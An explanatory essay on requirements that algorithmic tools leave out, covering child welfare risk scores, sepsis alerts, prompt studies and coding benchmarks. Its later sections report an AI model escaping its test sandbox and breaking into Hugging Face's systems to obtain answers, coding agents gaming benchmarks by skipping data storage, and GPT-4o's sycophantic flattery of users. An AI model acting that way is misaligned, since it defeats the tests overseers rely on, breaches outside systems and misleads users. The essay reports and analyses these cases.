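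Workers reached this view partly because some scores puzzled them. The tool shows a number without explaining it, so when a score seemed far too high or too low, they guessed which facts about the family had influenced it. They developed rough ideas about types of case, such as truancy or reports involving several people, and relied on the score more in some types than in others. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who objected that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

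Such guesses can be wrong. An old conviction may help to predict a court-ordered removal, in which case the model was predicting its target correctly and the worker was disagreeing with the target. Or the conviction may have barely affected the score, which was high for some other reason. A worker who sees only the score can't tell which of these happened.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar reasoning in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to extremely high and low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score clashed with their own judgement, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors, and lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to fit the score, but they did not object to algorithms on principle.

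The mismatch made the Allegheny tool less useful to its users, and Kawakami and colleagues found that it still caused tension after about five years. They did not measure its effect on children or families. State law limits the possible harm. The county must investigate certain allegations, including bodily injury and sexual abuse, whatever the score, so the tool matters mainly for reports of neglect.

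Accounts differ on whether the developers could have learned about this requirement earlier. Sivaraman and colleagues write that the developers built the tool without much input from the people who would make the decisions. *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, from the developers' research centre, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, instead presents the tool as an example of human-centred design and gives some of the credit to the agency's leadership. Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency's leaders may not share the concerns of its call screeners. The county's 2024 description still gives a two-year target.

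### How workers handled incorrect scores

A software fault in the Allegheny tool let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study what workers did when the score was wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they analysed 11,802 reports. At the time, the tool combined two models, one that predicted removal from home and one that predicted another report, and it showed the highest score that either gave to any child involved. A removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" recommendation to investigate, which staff could reject only with a supervisor's approval. Because of the fault, some inputs wrongly appeared as zero, and the displayed score sometimes differed from the correct one, usually by a small amount.

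The tool changed which reports workers investigated. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but the rate rose from 58 to 71 per cent for reports that qualified for the mandatory label under the correct calculation.

The workers didn't simply follow the tool, though. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports it labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. After investigators visited, the agency provided services in more than half of these underestimated cases and in only 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

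Workers could make these corrections because they had heard the call and could look up the county's records. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff who joined later would do as well. The 57 per cent figure is well above the overall rate of 45 per cent, so some families may have been investigated because of a mistaken label. However, families with that label may have been at higher risk than average anyway.

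A miscalculated score is a different fault from a mismatched target. Even the correct score, this study's standard, predicted removals and repeat reports rather than immediate danger. But if workers can use other information to compensate for a wrong score, they can plausibly do the same for a target that leaves something out.

Evidence on race also depends on the comparison. GroupLens compared workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone, and reports that the workers reduced the tool's racial disparities. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) instead compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3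 points, and reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The two findings suggest that workers and the tool together produced smaller disparities than either did alone.

Two of the three researchers in the before-and-after study belong to the team behind the tool. The researchers also report fewer false positives and false negatives for both Black and White children, but they define these errors by later removals, which is close to what the tool itself predicts. A child who was seriously harmed but not removed wouldn't count as a missed case. The result therefore provides little evidence about immediate danger, which was the call screeners' concern.

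### A randomised trial of a similar tool

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides a more independent test, using hospital records. It reports a randomised trial at another child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. The agency's tool also gave scores from 1 to 20 and predicted foster placement within two years. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and could consult the score for a randomly chosen set of families. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions, and could still investigate any family they chose.

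Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. A wider index of harm, also drawn from hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That average change is small, but access to the tool particularly helped workers protect children from the most severe 1 per cent of outcomes.

The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them some searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation and what had changed. Grimon and Mills think that workers were also considering which children an investigation would help, whereas the score estimated only each child's risk.

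A tool can therefore do considerable good even if its target omits things workers care about. The trial doesn't show that the omission was harmless, because no group received a score for immediate danger, and such a score might have helped more.

The result may not carry over to Allegheny either, where a high score makes investigation the default. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers who could consult the tool probably did better than they would have under a rule requiring investigation above a threshold. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the reduction in racial disparities was concentrated in high-risk reports, where the default usually applies. The two findings concern different outcomes at different agencies, so they don't settle whether such a default is wise.

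### Two sepsis alerts at one health system

The University of Pennsylvania Health System tried two sepsis alerts, one after the other, and most clinicians were unimpressed by both. *Development, Implementation, and Impact of an Automated Early Warning and Response System for Sepsis* (Umscheid, Betesh and colleagues, 2015) describes the first, which began in September 2012 and used a fixed rule instead of a trained model. The software checked six signs, including temperature, heart rate and blood pressure, and sent an alert when a patient met at least four criteria. The developers chose this threshold because a high proportion of such patients later went to intensive care, needed an emergency response team or died. After an alert, a nurse, a coordinator and a doctor or other provider had to examine the patient within 30 minutes.

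The threshold did not account for what staff already knew. The team thought the patient had sepsis after just over a third of alerts, but in more than 90 per cent of those cases they said they had already known. After almost half of the alerts, they thought the patient had no critical illness. By their own account, only about three or four alerts in every hundred revealed a case of sepsis they had missed.

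The alert was less redundant than this suggests. Guidi, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning and Response System*, surveyed clinicians within two hours of an alert. Among those who replied, 39 per cent of providers and 48 per cent of nurses said it had given them new information, and about half said it had changed the patient's care. A clinician who already knew the diagnosis could still have learned of a new abnormal reading. But only 33 per cent of providers and 40 per cent of nurses found the alert helpful.

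Treatment became faster. In the three hours after an alert, staff ordered antibiotics for 23 per cent of patients, compared with 13 per cent during an earlier period when the system ran without notifying anyone. Mortality was also lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The health system then developed a machine learning model to predict sepsis before it became obvious. In *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) report training it on the records of 162,212 patients, with 950 cases that met a strict definition of the target. Its AUC was 0.88. Once switched on, its alerts came a median of nearly five and a half hours before the onset of severe sepsis or septic shock.

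The extra time was hard to use because many patients looked stable when the alert arrived. The developers asked staff to examine these patients but did not specify any treatment. The share of patients who received a lactate test, which can reveal poor circulation, within three hours rose from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent. The share receiving antibiotics was almost unchanged, at 17.3 per cent before and 16.9 per cent after. Deaths within 30 days went from 9.8 to 9.4 per cent, a difference well within the range of chance. The alerts also took up staff time, since staff were asked to assess 2,137 patients at the bedside over eight months.

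More promisingly, the median time from the model's prediction to a patient's transfer to intensive care fell from 16 to 8 hours. The change came mainly from patients whose recent tests and treatment gave no sign that staff suspected sepsis, so the alert may have been most useful where it gave clinicians new information. But neither deaths nor the overall rate of transfers to intensive care fell in this group.

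The old problem also persisted with the new model. Giannini and colleagues suggest that the main reason for its limited effect may have been that it added little to what clinicians already predicted. *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System to Predict Sepsis*, an early summary of a survey about the new alert, reports that respondents who found the alert unhelpful complained of irrelevant findings and abnormalities they already knew about.

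The training target may have contributed to this. To train on clear cases, the developers required a positive blood culture together with low blood pressure or high lactate, even though up to half of sepsis cases have no confirmed source of infection. They also set the threshold to produce about ten alerts a day across three hospitals, because staff who receive too many tend to ignore them. As a result, the model caught only 26 per cent of cases in validation. Giannini and colleagues acknowledge that a more sensitive model might find subtler cases that clinicians are likely to overlook, but with more alerts.

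Clinicians needed an alert that told them something new when they could act on it, but these two requirements conflict. Early on, the patient may look too well to treat, and by the time treatment is clearly appropriate, staff may already suspect sepsis. Giannini and colleagues propose that future models predict general deterioration, such as death or transfer to intensive care, and avoid alerts about patients who staff already suspect are deteriorating. They did not test these changes.

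Later work on sepsis alerts supports both requirements. *Early warning systems: The neglected importance of timing* argues that such systems have underperformed partly because developers neglect timing when training and evaluating them. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, reports that they valued predictions paired with specific interventions.

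Evaluations often don't measure whether an alert improves care. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts in emergency care, only three of eleven studies examined real-world clinical outcomes. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent under standard care. Machine learning alerts can therefore speed up treatment, but an evaluation that measures only an alert's accuracy can't show whether it does so.

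### What audits, puzzling scores and disuse can miss

An audit can find a pattern that no individual user would see, but the auditors have to decide what to measure. Comparing illness between racial groups could reveal the problem with using health costs as a proxy for medical need, but it wouldn't show that a sepsis alert reached staff when there was nothing left for them to do.

The auditors' measure may also share the proxy's weakness. People with poor access to care are less likely to have a diagnosis on record, so a count of diagnoses would make them look healthier than they are and understate the bias. Judging the Allegheny tool by later removals raises a similar difficulty. Auditors also need access to scores and records, which an organisation may not give them.

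Users who notice puzzling scores can discover requirements that an auditor wouldn't think to test. They need knowledge of the case that is independent of the tool, and the score has to be surprising enough for them to notice. The caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts disregarded middling scores, so a mismatch that mostly affected those would probably go unnoticed. Users are also unlikely to question a score that reflects their own mistaken assumptions.

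According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's call screeners did not find out what happened to families after making a recommendation. So if a child with a low score later came to harm, the screener who took the call would have had no reason to reconsider the score.

Workers can't tell from a puzzling score alone what caused it. In Allegheny in 2016 and 2017, an oddly low score could have come from the long-term target, from the software fault, or from a correct prediction that the worker found hard to believe. Workers can also correct the effects of a fault without knowing that it exists. These corrections protect families, but they can leave developers unaware that anything needs fixing. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the Allegheny fault if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score.

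Disuse is easier to measure, because software can record how often people dismiss an alert or depart from a recommendation, but these records give little indication of why. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the non-profit Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that frequent false alarms lead clinicians to turn off some sepsis alerts without acknowledging them. Alerts that were redundant or came too early could produce the same record. Distinguishing these complaints at Pennsylvania required surveys.

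High use can be equally misleading. The earlier Pennsylvania alert required a bedside visit, and the whole team arrived within 30 minutes more than 90 per cent of the time, though most surveyed clinicians didn't find the alert helpful. Health systems applied the cost algorithm to millions of patients, so usage figures would not have revealed its bias.

A worker may depart from a score without having found a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that child welfare workers may trust a score as an estimate of one kind of risk and still decide on other grounds, such as a recent investigation or what the caller said.

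## Unstated requirements in language models and coding agents

The child welfare score and the second sepsis alert each predicted one target variable, so a team could in principle look at that variable and ask what it left out. A language model's objective has several parts. The company that builds the model trains it with rewards for good answers. A developer who uses it in an application writes a prompt, the instructions the model receives with each request. Many teams also run automatic tests and revise the prompt or the output until the output passes the tests.

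Suppose the hospital asks a language model to write a handover note for each patient who moves from triage to a ward. The ward nurses need the note to mention any missing blood oxygen reading, because they tend to assume that an unmentioned reading is normal. The company that trained the model rewarded clear, concise answers. The hospital's prompt asks for the main findings in under 150 words, and its test checks the length and the patient's name. A note that doesn't mention a missing reading can still be clear and concise, follow the prompt and pass the test.

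Adding the nurses' condition in any one place might be enough. The model may have learned in training to point out missing data, the hospital could add that instruction to the prompt, or the test could reject notes that fail to point it out. But the hospital controls only the prompt and the test, and the company can change the training without asking the hospital.

### Requirements the prompt leaves out

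In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that aren't in the prompt. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and drew up 20 requirements for each. Some came from developers' published prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested others by listing ways the task could go wrong and by looking for faults in the outputs of three smaller models. Three people then marked the requirements they thought were important, and the researchers kept those that at least one person had marked.

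Each prompt stated only 10 of a task's 20 requirements. The prompts rotated through the list so that every requirement appeared equally often, which let Yang and colleagues compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. A script or another language model checked whether the outputs met the requirements. On a sample, the language-model checkers agreed with human judgement 95.6 per cent of the time.

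Leaving a requirement out of the prompt cut the rate at which three models met it by 22.6 per cent on average, and by 93.1 per cent in the worst case. But in 41.1 per cent of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. For requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, that share was 70.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues think the share is higher for format requirements because many tasks have them in common, so companies train models to meet them.

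The figure was only 22.9 per cent for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. For example, a travel assistant should warn about the weather when it's likely to spoil the trip, and mention visas when the traveller is going abroad. Developers are also likely to overlook these requirements. Someone who tests a travel assistant with ten questions about domestic trips won't find out whether it mentions visas when it should.

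Developers don't seem to be good at telling which instructions a model needs. Models met 65.2 per cent of the requirements taken from published prompts even without being instructed to, so many of those instructions may have been redundant.

A model that meets an unstated requirement under one prompt may not meet it under another. The rate at which unstated requirements were met varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 per cent, more than twice that for stated requirements. The prompts differed only in which other requirements they included, so adding a line about tone might change how often the assistant mentions visas.

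The 41.1 per cent figure probably overstates how well the models perform. A language model or a developer had already put every requirement on the list into words, so the list couldn't include requirements that people recognise only when an output breaks them. A 98 per cent success rate is also too low for some requirements. An assistant that avoids suggesting dangerous activities at that rate still suggests one in 2 per cent of its answers.

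### When the model changes

Companies regularly replace their models with new versions, sometimes without telling the developers who use them. To see how this affects whether models meet unstated requirements, Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Most results stayed about the same or improved, but 22.9 per cent got worse. Compliance fell by more than 20 per cent after an update for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones.

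Even the minor update from the May to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made outputs 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim and 14 per cent less likely to mention customer support. A developer whose application depended on either feature might not have noticed the change, since no instruction or test referred to it.

### Why stating everything didn't work

Putting every requirement in the prompt does not ensure that a model meets them all. When a prompt contained one requirement, models met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. With 19 requirements, this fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3, so on average GPT-4o broke about three of the 19 per answer and Llama 3.3 about four.

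Some requirements conflicted with each other. For instance, making a product description easy to skim could break other rules about its format. But Yang and colleagues also saw large drops in compliance without an obvious conflict. With more requirements in the prompt, Llama became 63.9 per cent less likely to mention transport options, and GPT-4o became 81.3 per cent less likely to use analogies and examples when told to. Yang and colleagues attribute these drops to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

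A prompt can therefore reasonably leave out whatever the model does anyway. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing and wording instructions with two existing tools. One, OpenAI's prompt optimiser, rewrites a prompt without trying it out. The other, COPRO, tries several prompts and uses a language model to rate how well the outputs follow the prompt, so it cannot reward an output for meeting a requirement that the prompt omits.

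Their first method, COPRO-R, replaces that rating with separate checks for all the requirements, including those not in the prompt. The second treats each requirement as a switch, where 1 means "state it" and 0 means "leave it out", and looks for the setting r that gives the highest average score f(r):

r* = argmax f(r), where r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) and each rᵢ is 0 or 1

Twenty requirements allow 2²⁰ settings, or about a million, but the method was limited to nine prompts. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on the results so far.

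The table shows how often Llama 3.3 met the requirements after each method revised prompts that originally stated 19 of them. Prompt length is in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

| Method | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 315 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 887 |
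| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 264 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 279 |
| Bayesian method | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 168 |

COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian method 3.8, with prompts about half as long. Neither helped much with travel advice, where both gained less than a point, which is within the normal variation between prompts. Yang and colleagues chose the model for this comparison because it was weak at following instructions, so a stronger model might gain less. In a further test on a website-building prompt that programmers had shared online, scores rose from 44.1 per cent to 53.5 with COPRO-R and 47.4 with the Bayesian method.

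Both methods need a list of requirements and a reliable check for each one. The hospital could use them to find out whether its prompt should mention missing oxygen readings, but only after a nurse had raised the issue. A requirement that is safe to leave out of the prompt today may need an instruction after the next model update, so Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the full list separate from the prompt and checking every requirement whenever the model changes.

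### Recent models

The models in these experiments are now old. Two papers from November 2026 tested much newer ones, but neither repeated the comparison between stated and unstated requirements, so neither updates the 41.1 per cent figure.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday jobs, such as comparing products or planning a trip. The agents were language models that could search the web, run programs and write files. For each job, at least three people agreed on what a satisfactory result had to include, both what the user asked for and what they would reasonably expect without asking. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for example, needs advice about cold weather. An AI judge scored each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, an agent needed at least 85 per cent overall and no part below 3.

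Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 54.55 per cent of the jobs. The agents lost more points for unsupported claims and missing information than for overlooking unstated needs. Four high-scoring agents lost points for overlooking an unstated need in 16.5 per cent of parts, compared with 22.3 per cent for six cheaper agents. In both groups, these made up about 29 per cent of the parts that lost points. Most of the better agents' deductions were small, from 5 to 4.

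Sometimes the agent never considered the need. One user wanted a quick check of the market before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out to holidaymakers. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but didn't look up whether local rules allow short-term rentals of whole homes. If they don't, the plan fails however strong the market is. The better agents made this kind of mistake in 7.5 of every 100 parts and the cheaper ones in 12.6.

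In other cases, the agent found information the user needed but left it out. One user asked for official US pay figures, with software developers standing in for machine learning engineers. GPT-6.1 Sol discovered that the figures also covered quality-assurance analysts and testers, but didn't mention this in its table or summary. The better agents left out such information almost as often as the others, in 9.0 of every 100 parts against 9.6. More capable models may be better at working out what a user needs without being much better at reporting it.

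These results depend on what the curators considered a reasonable expectation, and real users might disagree with the curators. Even with the same written standards, two people who scored a sample agreed only moderately (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance). The AI judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

A user can also mention a requirement without saying how to judge it. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) asked two agents, one with an OpenAI model and one with an Anthropic model, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. The prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth potential in one version and to long-term resilience in another, and a third version gave no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, for 36 reports in all.

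Of the 24 reports with a priority, 21 focused on it, so checking only whether the agents followed instructions would have found little wrong. But the agents judged growth differently. When the OpenAI agent ranked the companies in its growth reports, it weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft. The Anthropic agent looked at how fast each company was growing and favoured Alphabet. An investor who asked only one agent would have received a recommendation that depended on how that agent judged growth, which the investor hadn't chosen and might not have noticed.

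No agent asked what the priority meant, but the researchers ran the agents without further user input, so an agent in a normal conversation might behave differently. The agents also differed in their tools and settings, so the results can't show whether the models themselves caused the disagreement. The unstated criteria mattered less for resilience. All nine reports that named a more resilient company chose Microsoft, although their reasons partly differed.

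### A missing protection in the training reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily (sycophancy). The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains its models with several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of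 how its models should behave.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the cause.

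A small invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × main + w × approval

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one when w = 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66), but lower when w = 0.4 (0.68 to 0.72). Two changes that each raise w by 0.2 from 0 would therefore pass when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer score higher.

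Unlike the nurse's condition in the triage example, this requirement was already written down, since the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. But none of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. The standard evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and the safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. The results suggested that people liked the new model, but this was weak evidence against sycophancy because training had rewarded the same kind of approval that the trial measured.

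Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk before. OpenAI had to weigh these vague impressions against good figures. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI withdrew it after users reported fawning replies. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation,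 to reduce the fawning quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

Users thus helped cause the problem and reveal it. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked one answer, but a person who enjoys one compliment can still object to a weekend of them.

OpenAI then promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and planned an optional early trial in which users could give direct feedback. The first account had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account includes results showing whether these plans worked.

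The company also said it had not fully appreciated how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in such advice than in a recipe, so the requirement to avoid it had become more important, but the release tests still didn't measure it.

### Reward hacking in automatic tests

Coding agents write and edit software, often revising it until it passes a set of tests. One key-value store became six times faster by not saving its users' values, and it still passed every correctness test. Krentsel and colleagues explain that it kept only a seed, a starting number from which it could recalculate the benchmark's values. It could not have returned a customer's address, because an address can't be recalculated from a seed.

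Krentsel and colleagues use this case to define reward hacking. It occurs when the evaluator accepts an implementation that stakeholders would reject, and optimisation selected it because the unwanted behaviour raised its score by exploiting a requirement gap or a model gap. The store exploited both gaps, because its written requirements didn't cover saving values and the benchmark's values were unlike real data. Using random values in the benchmark would have prevented this exploit, but a store that lost everything in a power cut might still have passed if nobody had asked for data to survive a crash.

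By this definition, an ordinary bug that the tests miss isn't reward hacking. Many programs use locks to stop two operations from changing the same data at once. If a programmer forgets a lock and the tests don't catch it, that is a mistake. But an agent is reward hacking if it removes the locks to make the program run faster and the tests never create the conditions in which the locks matter, even if it doesn't intend any deception.

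An unstated requirement can cause a failure even when the test data is realistic. Some large AI models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each piece of input to a few of them. An optimiser whose objective was to balance the load between experts improved its score by sending no work to some of them. The objective didn't state that every expert had to receive work.

This definition of reward hacking is narrower than everyday usage. If a coding agent wrote a program that recognised only the four patients with low blood oxygen in the hospital's test set, Krentsel and colleagues would call this an evaluation gap, but many people would call it reward hacking. The distinction helps in deciding what to fix. More thorough tests would catch that program, but tests based only on the written requirements may miss a data store that doesn't save data if nobody wrote down that it should.

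Human programmers face the same incomplete instructions, but they usually know what a store is for. Krentsel and colleagues argue that AI agents can't be relied on to apply such knowledge. They also argue that agents try far more versions than human programmers do, learning from each error message and benchmark score what the evaluator will accept. More AI reviewers may not help if they work from the same incomplete requirements.

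Unstated requirements can also lead to security breaches. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test escaped its restricted environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's reference solutions. Krentsel and colleagues classify this as reward hacking because the task rewarded obtaining solutions without requiring the model to work them out inside the test environment, which the organisers had wrongly assumed was sealed.

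### Grading code by whether a maintainer would accept it

Bad code can also pass tests without any reward hacking. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, counts a change as correct if it passes selected tests. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit in which 7.8 per cent of these "correct" changes failed the developers' own tests. Passing all the tests still wouldn't show that a project's maintainers would want the code.

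*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to measure that. It uses tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria.

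The tests the agent can't see are only part of the grade. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version, lists criteria for correct behaviour, not breaking existing features, clean style and following the project's conventions. Some criteria are blocking, so an agent that fails one scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

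Many criteria cover things maintainers expect without saying so, such as reusing the project's existing code and writing tests that would catch a bug. Version 2.0 puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent finds and fixes both.

Cognition contrasts FrontierCode with Terminal-Bench 4.0, where one task is to write a faster version of a program that compares networks. The prompt lists the features the agent can ignore, describes what the hidden tests check and requires the new version to be at least 5,000 times faster. The task measures whether a model can solve a hard problem once someone has defined it. FrontierCode also measures whether the model can work out requirements that the prompt leaves out.

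The unstated requirements in FrontierCode are easier to discover than many of those Yang and colleagues studied. An agent can learn a project's conventions by reading its existing code, but a model can't tell from a travel question that the developer wants visa reminders. A low score on a thoroughness criterion is therefore more clearly the agent's fault.

Cognition published these scores in October 2026, using each model's best setting for reasoning effort:

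| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the highest in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

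The two leading models lost about ten points between versions, while most of the others lost more than 20. Version 2.0 has stricter criteria, but it also has bigger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines of code on average. The overall scores don't separate these two effects, so the larger drops don't establish that the weaker models are much worse at inferring unstated requirements. A score of 45.5 per cent also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge that share of the changes, because a change can earn partial marks.

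FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply in practice. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the real project adopted. Cognition's reviews often found subtle cases that the original code handled badly, and in one project an AI agent found a security flaw, which the company reported to the maintainers. The people who first wrote and approved the code had therefore missed some of the requirements in the final criteria.

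## Finding missing requirements before a model is finished

The call screeners who puzzled over child welfare scores and the users who complained about ChatGPT's flattery were reacting to systems already in use. A team that learns of a requirement before release can change the target variable or drop the plan without having to withdraw a system. To find requirements this early, it can interview people before building a model, test an early version in simulated situations, or show experts a rough model and see what they object to.

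### Asking before modelling

Elicitation means finding out what people need from a system, most often by interviewing them. It is part of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that determines what a system must do. Researchers have paid little attention to elicitation for machine learning systems. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, sorted 163 papers by topic and placed only nine under eliciting and specifying requirements. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) still describes requirements engineering as the least studied phase of the software development life cycle.

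In an early study, *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each. Two worked in research, one on software for cars, and one in finance. They were making decisions that should depend on what stakeholders need, such as which metric to use and which data to leave out, and their customers were poorly placed to check those decisions. One interviewee said that customers don't understand performance measures.

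The same interviewee gave the example of a company that wants to pick out women aged 20 to 40, who make up 15 per cent of the population. A model with a precision of 60 per cent, meaning that 60 per cent of the people it picks belong to the group, is four times as good as picking people at random, though the figure may sound mediocre. Another interviewee gave the reverse case. If 10 per cent of the entries in a dataset are wrong, a program that never reports an error is useless, even though it is 90 per cent accurate.

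Asking a customer how accurate a model must be is therefore unlikely to reveal much. Vogelsang and Borg recommend explaining the measures in the customer's terms and asking whether false alarms and missed cases are equally bad. The answer would have been enough to choose between triage models A and B, which made the same number of errors but of different kinds.

Interviews can also reveal faults in the data that testing won't. One interviewee described training data that an organisation also used to monitor the staff who entered it, so staff entered whatever satisfied the incentive system. The model seemed to perform well during development because the test data had the same fault, but its results were useless in practice. Asking the staff what happened when their figures looked bad might have revealed the problem before the model was trained.

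Other questions are hard to answer until a model exists. Data protection law required one interviewee to obtain consent for specific uses of personal data. The interviewee expected to need about 20 of 100 available features but couldn't know which 20, so had to ask for consent to use them all. The legal department then objected to collecting 80 features that nobody was using.

Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists and no customers, so their account of what customers failed to understand comes only from the data scientists. They also didn't test whether their recommendations lead to better models.

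### A diagram of requirements for a diabetes app

A team can also work through a standard list of questions. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, with an app that reminds people with type 2 diabetes to get up when they have been sitting too long. Their catalogue of questions covers six areas, and the study used three of them: what users need, what the trained model needs and what data it needs. The researchers questioned the project manager, the data scientist and the software engineer separately, for one to two hours each, and put the answers into diagrams that all three could see and edit.

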